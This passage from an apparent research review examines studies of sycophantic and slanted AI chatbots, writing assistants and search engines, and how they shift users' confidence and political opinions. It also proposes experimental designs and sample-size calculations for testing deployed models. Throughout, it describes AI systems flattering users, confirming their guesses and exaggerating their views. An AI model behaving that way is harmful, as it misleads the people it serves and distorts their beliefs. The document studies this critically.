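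Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment covered 30 decisions from economics and related fields, including saving, forecasting and whether to support a policy. Each participant made ten of these decisions and stated a leaning before each one. They made some alone, some after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, and some after chatting with a chatbot told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

When people decided alone, the average choices of the two sides were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, and the more sycophantic one narrowed it by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. Neither chatbot polarised people compared with deciding alone. But if the researchers had compared only the two chatbots, as Cheng and colleagues did, they would have found that sycophancy polarises people, because it cancelled the narrowing that an ordinary chat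 produced. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

The likely explanation is that even a sycophantic chatbot gives people some arguments against their leaning that they may not have thought of. About 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. Across decisions, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments went with about 0.011 standard deviations less narrowing. If that trend continued, a chatbot would start to push people apart when slightly over 80% of its arguments supported their leaning. This rough extrapolation may explain why Rathje and colleagues' affirming chatbots, which presented one-sided facts, had the opposite effect. In both studies the balance of arguments mattered more than flattery, so an audit that counts compliments would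 miss the more important influence.

The size of the narrowing is less certain than its direction. Three of the decisions had only two options, so any added randomness would pull the sides together. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choices for those three, the narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13. The result also may not carry over to gun control or a quarrel with a sister, because few people tie their identity to how they split a savings budget.

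The effect of agreement may also depend on who agrees. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) compared chatbots that behaved as people expected of each political side with chatbots that defied those expectations, either by disagreeing with users as a political ally or by agreeing with them as an opponent. The chatbots that defied expectations reduced polarisation. Agreement from an apparent opponent may make the other side seem less hostile, but a sycophantic assistant usually has no declared side.

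### How agreement can mislead a rational user

Repeated agreement can mislead people who are neither vain nor gullible. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modelled a user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The user starts with some data and tells the chatbot a hypothesis. An unbiased chatbot would reply with a new observation from the real world, but a sycophantic one replies with an observation from a world in which the hypothesis is true. The user mistakes this observation for independent evidence.

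Suppose users think hypotheses A and B equally likely, and a certain kind of evidence turns up 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is (invented figures). A user who guesses A gets that evidence 80% of the time and becomes 80% sure of A. The other 20% of the time, the user gets the opposite evidence and becomes 20% sure of A. The average belief in A among these users is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. By the same arithmetic, it is 0.32 among users who guess B. If half the users guess each hypothesis, the overall average is still 0.50.

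Batista and Griffiths proved that this happens in general. If *d*<sub>1</sub> is the chatbot's reply, then averaging over all the guesses and replies gives

average of *p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>, *d*<sub>1</sub>) = *p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>)

The average belief stays the same after any number of rounds, although individual users become surer of their guesses. This is the averaging problem again, this time with a mathematical proof. The proof assumes that people state each hypothesis with a probability equal to their confidence in it, so a user who is 60% sure of A says "A" 60% of the time. If everyone instead stated the hypothesis they thought most likely, the average would move towards whichever view was already more popular.

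The researchers then tested 557 people on a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

| How the chatbot behaved | People who found the rule (%) |
|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5 |
| Gave sequences that broke the person's guess | 14.1 |
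| Had instructions to praise the person's thinking | 11.8 |
| Gave sequences that fitted the person's guess | 8.4 |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot rarely found the rule, yet it inflated their confidence about as much as a chatbot explicitly instructed to be sycophantic. The researchers had predicted a difference between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that broke it, but the difference they found could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). The evidence that random sequences worked better is much stronger. More people dropped out of that group, but even if all the dropouts had failed, about 25% of the group would have found the rule.

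The ordinary chatbot may have confirmed people's guesses by extending the most obvious pattern, rather than by tailoring its answers to please them. Many people who see 2-4-6 guess that the numbers go up by two, and the most obvious continuation, 8-10-12, fits that guess. An autocomplete model similarly adds criticism to a text that opens with criticism.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) models whole conversations. In each round, the user states a view. With probability π, the chatbot picks the reply that will most increase the user's confidence in that view; otherwise it replies impartially. The paper defines a "delusional spiral" as a growing belief in the false hypothesis, and calls it catastrophic if the user's confidence passes a set threshold. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes the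 loop with an example: a user has a hunch about a pattern in stock prices, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version.

Even the ideal reasoner in this model is vulnerable. The chatbot does not favour either hypothesis, so two users with opposite hunches could spiral in opposite directions. But both models start with a user who believes the chatbot is impartial, and Chandra and colleagues also consider one who suspects it of sycophancy. Real users may give less weight to a chatbot's praise, as employers do with glowing references. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this as one possible reason their participants did not polarise.

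### Confidence, reconsideration and trust

Participants in the election experiments mostly reported whom they would vote for and how they rated the candidates. A sycophantic chatbot might leave those answers unchanged while making people surer of them, less willing to reconsider, or more inclined to come back for advice.

Greater confidence is a problem only if people have not become more accurate. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, on decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations and raised their certainty by 0.14, so the extra confidence was at least partly justified. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more and reduced errors less, so measuring only confidence would have made it look more helpful. The difference in errors, however, was not always significant.

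Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to reconsider through people's behaviour as well as their self-reports. Participants in the imagined dilemmas wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis of these messages, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. A study of political opinions could similarly offer people an article from the other side and record whether they open it.

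People seem to prefer chatbots that agree with them to ones that criticize them, but without wanting ever more agreement. Two studies compared agreement with criticism. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it, and Rathje and colleagues' participants thought affirming chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already agreeable, with a more sycophantic one, and their participants found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable.

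Trust is also a poor substitute for measuring influence. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted a reply less when they believed an AI system, rather than a person, had written it, but it influenced them just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels with no label. The researchers decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of *d* = 0.15 or more. This is a stricter standard than finding no significant difference, which is all the 2026 writing experiment showed about its warnings.

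Some outcomes take weeks to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic chatbot as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. When people could choose a response style, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

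### When the user is right

A model that agrees with a user who says the Earth is round is not being sycophantic. Any measure that only counts agreement will penalise it anyway, and developers who train against that measure may produce a model that argues with users who are right.

The problem affects one of the best-known benchmark figures. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three models, all now old, questions about mathematics and medicine, then objected to their answers. They reported sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases. But Batista and Griffiths note that the models changed from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. In about three-quarters of the sycophantic cases, the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one. It may have given in too easily, but the user ended up with better information. *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses the same benchmark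 and counts only the changes from right to wrong.

Newer tests distinguish justified changes of position from unjustified ones. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions and resists incorrect ones, so a model can't score well by always agreeing or always disagreeing. The judging rules in *FIGS* (2026) flag a model that reverses its position under pressure "without new reasons", so a model can still change its position when the user offers a good argument. This approach also works for questions with no agreed answer, but someone has to decide what counts as a new reason.

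A user's opinion can be evidence. A doctor who says that a dose looks wrong is probably worth listening to. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests whether models treat users differently from other sources. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence in which the user, a neutral third party, an expert or a reference work endorsed a wrong option. If the model switches to the wrong option equally often for every source, it is too credulous in general, and training it to resist users could also teach it to ignore good information.

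In experiments on people, researchers can distinguish an informative model from a sycophantic one by calculating the signed shift separately for people who start out right and people who start out wrong. An informative model should strengthen the first group's beliefs and weaken the second group's, while a sycophantic model strengthens both. Over the whole sample, an informative model could also have a positive signed shift if most people started out right. This approach doesn't work for questions of value, such as whether the death penalty is just, because nobody can say who started out right. For those questions, researchers can still test whether the model gives opposite advice to people with opposite views.

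### Little evidence from autocomplete

Almost all of this evidence comes from chatbots, not inline writing assistants. The co-writing experiments used assistants that researchers had given an opinion, and Bhat and colleagues caution that their findings apply most strongly to assistants of this kind.

The most relevant study of writing help that follows the writer's own view is *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political propositions, and an AI model turned each person's rating, notes or draft into a full paragraph. When asked to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, they changed it only 23% of the time. People readily accept text that follows their stated view, but these writers had already worked out and written down their opinions before they saw the text, whereas an inline suggestion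 appears while the writer is still deciding what to say.

Existing data could provide a first estimate of how agreeable suggestions affect beliefs. In the 2026 experiment on the death penalty and other issues, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote. The assistant's side did not depend on those opinions, so it happened to agree with some writers. These writers could be compared with people in the control group who started with the same opinion. The assistant did not adapt to the writer as a sycophantic one would, but its suggestions to these writers would have looked much the same.

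A purpose-built experiment would again record opinions weeks ahead, then randomly assign people to write alone or with an assistant that is told to support their side, told to oppose it, or given no instructions. The group whose assistant has no instructions would show whether ordinary next-word prediction is enough to entrench a writer's opinion. People who spend five minutes defending their own view may become surer of it without any help. Researchers would need to use the group writing alone to correct for this effect, as well as for drift towards the middle, before attributing any change to the assistant.

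## Would the effects appear with ordinary models in everyday use?

The experiments on slanted systems show what a company could do if it set out to influence its users, but they are weaker evidence about what existing products do. The researchers chose which side the system favored and usually made the slant strong. The voters often knew nothing about the candidates, and participants searched or wrote because the study required it. Each of these choices makes an effect easier to detect and probably larger than it would be in ordinary use.

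Many studies of chatbots are limited because they tell the model to argue for one side, an instruction commercial chatbots don't normally have. For example, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) told four commercial models to argue for one side on immigration or the minimum wage, then measured people's attitudes as soon as the conversation ended.

A model can favor one side without being instructed to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compared voice conversations in which a model was assigned a side to argue and conversations in which it was not. Opinions shifted in a particular direction even when the model had no assigned side, and the model was most persuasive when its assigned side matched that direction. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, found that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes. Both results could be right,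 because a model may favor a side on some topics and not on others.

### Writing help without an imposed slant

The largest study of ordinary writing help is *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, by Röttger, Hackenburg, Kirk and Summerfield. Across three experiments, 2,939 people in the UK wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another version from each person's rating, notes or draft. Nobody told the models which side to favour. In the main experiment, writers preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

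A separate group of 11,091 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. The table shows, on scales from 0 to 100, how AI help changed the readers' impressions in the main experiment and how acceptable writers found each kind of change.

| With AI help, the writer or text seemed | Change in readers' ratings | Writers' acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
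| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also seemed more confident, more optimistic, less angry, better educated and richer. The three models distorted these impressions in much the same way. The distortions were smaller when a model had the writer's full draft to improve, but did not disappear.

The change in apparent extremity resembles sycophancy more than a fixed slant, because it exaggerates the views of supporters and opponents alike.

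Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, so Röttger and colleagues tested whether a warning would make them more careful. They showed 669 new writers no warning or a notice describing how AI tends to change a text, such as by making political opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own. Each notice went to fewer than 200 writers, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But the results suggest that many people will accept some distortion in exchange for a clearer paragraph.

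The researchers next tried to change the text itself. Adding an instruction to preserve the writer's position reduced the extra extremity of the AI paragraphs only from 7.4 points to 6.2, a drop that could have been chance. They then used the readers' ratings to train two reward models, programs that predict how people will judge a text. One predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would seem, and the other used the writer's notes to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The system generated several AI paragraphs and picked the one whose predicted extremity was closest to the writer's.

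This cut the extra extremity to 3.4 points, but writers then preferred the AI version only 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%. The chosen paragraphs also gained less in clarity and apparent confidence, two qualities writers liked. A company that trains its assistant to please writers therefore has a reason to leave the distortion in.

In a further experiment, 7,996 readers gave their own opinions before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did. The advantage was 2.87 points where AI had changed readers' impressions most, and was not significant where it had changed them least. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the distortion caused the advantage. Another possibility is that the original paragraphs in the high-distortion group were weaker, since AI help changed weak writing most. Any competent rewrite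 would then have had a larger advantage in that group.

These experiments measured how readers saw the writers and how far readers were persuaded. The researchers did not ask the writers for their opinions again afterwards, so they could not tell whether the writers' own beliefs had changed. Someone who approves a more extreme version of their opinion might come to hold it, as self-perception theory would predict.

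### From laboratory percentages to votes

Researchers have also used laboratory results to estimate effects on real elections. Epstein and Robertson proposed a formula for the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn in a two-candidate race:

*W* = *i* × *u* × VMP

Here *i* is the share of voters with internet access, *u* is the share of those voters who are undecided, and VMP is vote manipulation power. If 80% have access, 10% of them are undecided and VMP is 25%, then *W* = 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2%. That would be enough to matter, since about a quarter of national elections are won by less than 3%.

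The multiplication is sound if undecided voters start out evenly split, because VMP then equals the margin among them. The inputs are less secure:

- Using internet access for *i* assumes that everyone who is online looks up the candidates and sees slanted results.
- Using *u* assumes that undecided people vote as often as everyone else.
- Using a laboratory VMP assumes that a preference stated minutes after a search will last until election day, whatever else the voter reads.

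The result depends heavily on which VMP is used. With the 10.6% from the Indian experiment, the same calculation gives about 0.8%, or slightly less because India's race had three candidates.

Epstein, Aries and colleagues used a longer chain of assumptions to estimate that slanted search suggestions could have shifted between 1.48 million and 2 million votes in the 2016 US presidential election.

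| Step | Figure used | People remaining (millions) | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who voted | 138.8 million | 138.8 | This is a count, not an assumption. |
| Undecided six months earlier | 20% | 27 | Surveys suggest a higher share, but some "undecided" voters already lean towards a party. |
| Look up election information | 60% to 80% | 16.2 to 21.6 | People may look things up without using them to choose a candidate. |
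| Click a search suggestion | 23% | 3.7 to 5.0 | This is a general click rate, not one for searches about candidates. |
| Switch to the favoured candidate | 40% | 1.48 to 2.0 | The experiment found a much smaller net shift. |

The 40% comes from the claim that suggestions can turn an even split into 90/10, which the experiment does not support. In the group that saw four positive suggestions, the net gain was 24 votes per 100 people, which would reduce the estimate to between 0.9 and 1.2 million. Removing negative suggestions for only one candidate would gain roughly 14 votes per 100 people, or 0.5 to 0.7 million in total.

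Even these figures come from Americans judging unfamiliar Australian politicians. In May 2016, Epstein's group tested slanted search results about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on undecided Americans, and one search gained the favoured candidate about 6.5 votes per 100. At that rate, the total would be between 240,000 and 330,000.

The estimate could be too low, because over six months more than 23% of people would probably click at least one suggestion, and many would see slanted suggestions repeatedly. The calculation also assumes that all other influences cancel out and that no rival search engine counteracts the slant. Because so many steps are uncertain, the result is closer to a scenario than a measurement.

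The figure of 1.5 to 2 million votes is an estimate of what Google could have done, and the Daily Caller News Foundation accurately described it as a theoretical shift. But in his 2023 Senate testimony, Epstein said that Google had actually shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton in 2016.

That figure came from a different project, which Kruzel (2019) examined for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*. Epstein's team had recruited 95 people, 21 of them undecided, and paid online workers to judge whether the recruits' search results were biased. The team discarded Gmail users' results, which were less biased, arguing that Google might have targeted those users with unbiased results. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a professor at Northwestern University, told Kruzel that the paper did not explain how the team got from these searches to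 millions of votes. Google denied ever altering results to influence political opinion.

A later estimate has a similar problem. The Los Angeles Times article *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* reports that Epstein attributed 35,455 votes in three California districts in 2018 to Google's results. He had tracked dozens of undecided voters and found that Google mostly showed them mainstream news outlets, while Yahoo and Bing more often showed very conservative ones. This difference does not establish which search engine is slanted. A page of mainstream news is also not equivalent to the laboratory lists, which put the most one-sided pages first.

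### Repetition, fading and competing information

People search and write every day, so small effects might add up. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports three experiments in which Epstein, Newland and Tang gave 1,488 Americans slanted or balanced content. Most participants went through three rounds in one sitting. The table shows VMP after each round.

| Simulated service | Candidates | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
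|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | Clinton and Trump | 14.3 | 20.2 | 22.6 |
| X (Twitter) | Morrison and Shorten | 49.7 | 61.8 | 69.1 |
| Alexa | Morrison and Shorten | 72.1 | 91.2 | 98.6 |

In all three experiments, most of the shift came in the first round, which fits the earlier finding that the first query in a search session matters most. VMP was far lower for Clinton and Trump, whom participants rated about 8 out of 10 for familiarity.

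The search experiment also had a group that searched only once, and its VMP was 11.5%. The researchers reported that this was significantly lower than the 22.6% after three searches (*p* = 0.006), but their test treats VMP as if it were a share of people. The published figures imply that the favoured candidates gained 11 votes among the 176 people who searched once and 19 among the 176 who searched three times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the 11-point scale of voting preference, the group that searched once moved by 0.62 points and the group that searched three times moved by 0.60. The evidence that repetition strengthens the effect is therefore weak for slanted search results, but stronger for the other two services.

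Epstein and his co-authors say their findings don't show how long the shifts last. The best evidence on this comes from research on chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with a model and answered the same questions before and after. When the researchers contacted some of them again a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Other effects may fade more completely. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a shift in people's priorities towards personal values as temporary.

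Repeated exposure can partly make up for fading. Suppose 40% of an effect survives each month and every new exposure adds the same amount. With one exposure a month, the total would level off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of a single exposure. With one a week, it would level off at about five times that effect. These are probably overestimates, because later exposures seem to add less than the first.

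Competing information should also make the effects smaller, even if it is balanced. Voters who read a lot about both candidates become familiar with them, and slanted results have moved people less when they knew the candidates well.

A warning is another kind of competing information. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning gave people some protection when they saw it before conversations in which a model tried to change their minds. Similar warnings did not help people who wrote with a slanted assistant, so the result may not apply to suggested text.

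### Changing real searches

Researchers can study ordinary use without the company's cooperation by changing what appears in people's browsers. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used this method to measure how much power search engines have over web traffic. Its 85 participants installed a browser extension and then searched as usual for up to five months. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone or changed it, for example by swapping two results. It made the change in about 40 milliseconds, too quickly for people to notice.

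The cleaned data contained 45,625 clicks. Google's top result normally got 43% of clicks, but only 24% when the extension moved it to second place. It lost more than half of its clicks when the extension moved it to third. Rank therefore strongly affects what people click, even when they are searching for their own purposes.

The experiment did not measure opinions. To protect privacy, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did not store the queries or the sites people visited, so the data can't show whether people follow rank as closely when they search for political information. The researchers recruited participants by contacting them personally, not by sampling the public.

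A version that measured opinions would have to keep each person in the same group throughout, because opinions carry over from one search to the next. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues could randomise each search separately because a swap in one search should hardly affect clicks in the next. The sample would therefore be 85 people instead of 45,625 clicks, and splitting 85 people into two groups could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.6 or larger. The changes to the search results would also have to be subtle. The European Commission had to stop a similar experiment on Bing after a week because the rearranged results were too poor.

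An extension could do the same for writing assistants by hiding or replacing suggestions for randomly selected users. It could record on the user's own machine whether a document concerned one of the study's topics, and send the researchers only that label.

### How to test a deployed model

No published experiment has compared the opinions of people who use an ordinary inline writing assistant with those of a randomly assigned group who don't. A good test would have four groups:

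| Group | What participants use | What comparing it with the unmodified model measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The product as the company sells it | – |
| Balanced | The same product, adjusted to support both sides equally | The effect of the model's own lean |
| Static text | A fixed page of suggestions that the model wrote for someone else | The effect of getting suggestions while writing |
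| No help | An ordinary text editor | The total effect of using the product |

The researchers would ask people for their opinions on a wide range of topics several weeks before the writing began, just after the writing period, and again at least a month later. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* used a follow-up of this length. The researchers would compare average opinions to find a fixed slant, and use the signed shift, which tracks movement towards each person's original side, to find sycophancy.

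The balanced version would need an audit before the experiment began. Choosing among several candidate texts is a better starting point because it worked, while Röttger and colleagues' instruction to preserve the writer's position barely did. Topics where the evidence clearly favours one side would need separate treatment.

The static page should cover the same topic and come from a participant with similar opinions, to keep the content comparable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message. Inline suggestions may or may not have a similar advantage.

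The main obstacle is the number of participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

people. For *d* = 0.2, about the effect of the deliberately slanted assistants in 2023, this is 392 per group. An ordinary model probably has a smaller effect. For *d* = 0.05, the number rises to about 6,270 per group, or 25,000 people in all.

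An effect of 0.05 would be too small to notice in any one person, but it would turn an even split of opinion into roughly 52/48. Hundreds of millions of people use AI to write, so a shift of that size could matter.

Adjusting for people's earlier opinions reduces the number of participants needed. If answers given before and after have a correlation of *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, it would drop from 25,000 to about 12,800. A sample of that size is large but feasible, since Röttger and colleagues recruited almost 20,000 readers across their experiments.

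Other features of everyday use raise the required sample size again. If only half the people given an assistant use it, an effect of 0.2 among users becomes an average of 0.1, and each group needs 1,568 people instead of 392. The researchers should still include the non-users in the analysis to keep the groups comparable. A follow-up also needs more people if the effect fades. If 40% of an effect of 0.2 remains after a month, the follow-up has to detect 0.08, which takes 2,450 people per group, plus extra people to replace those who drop out.
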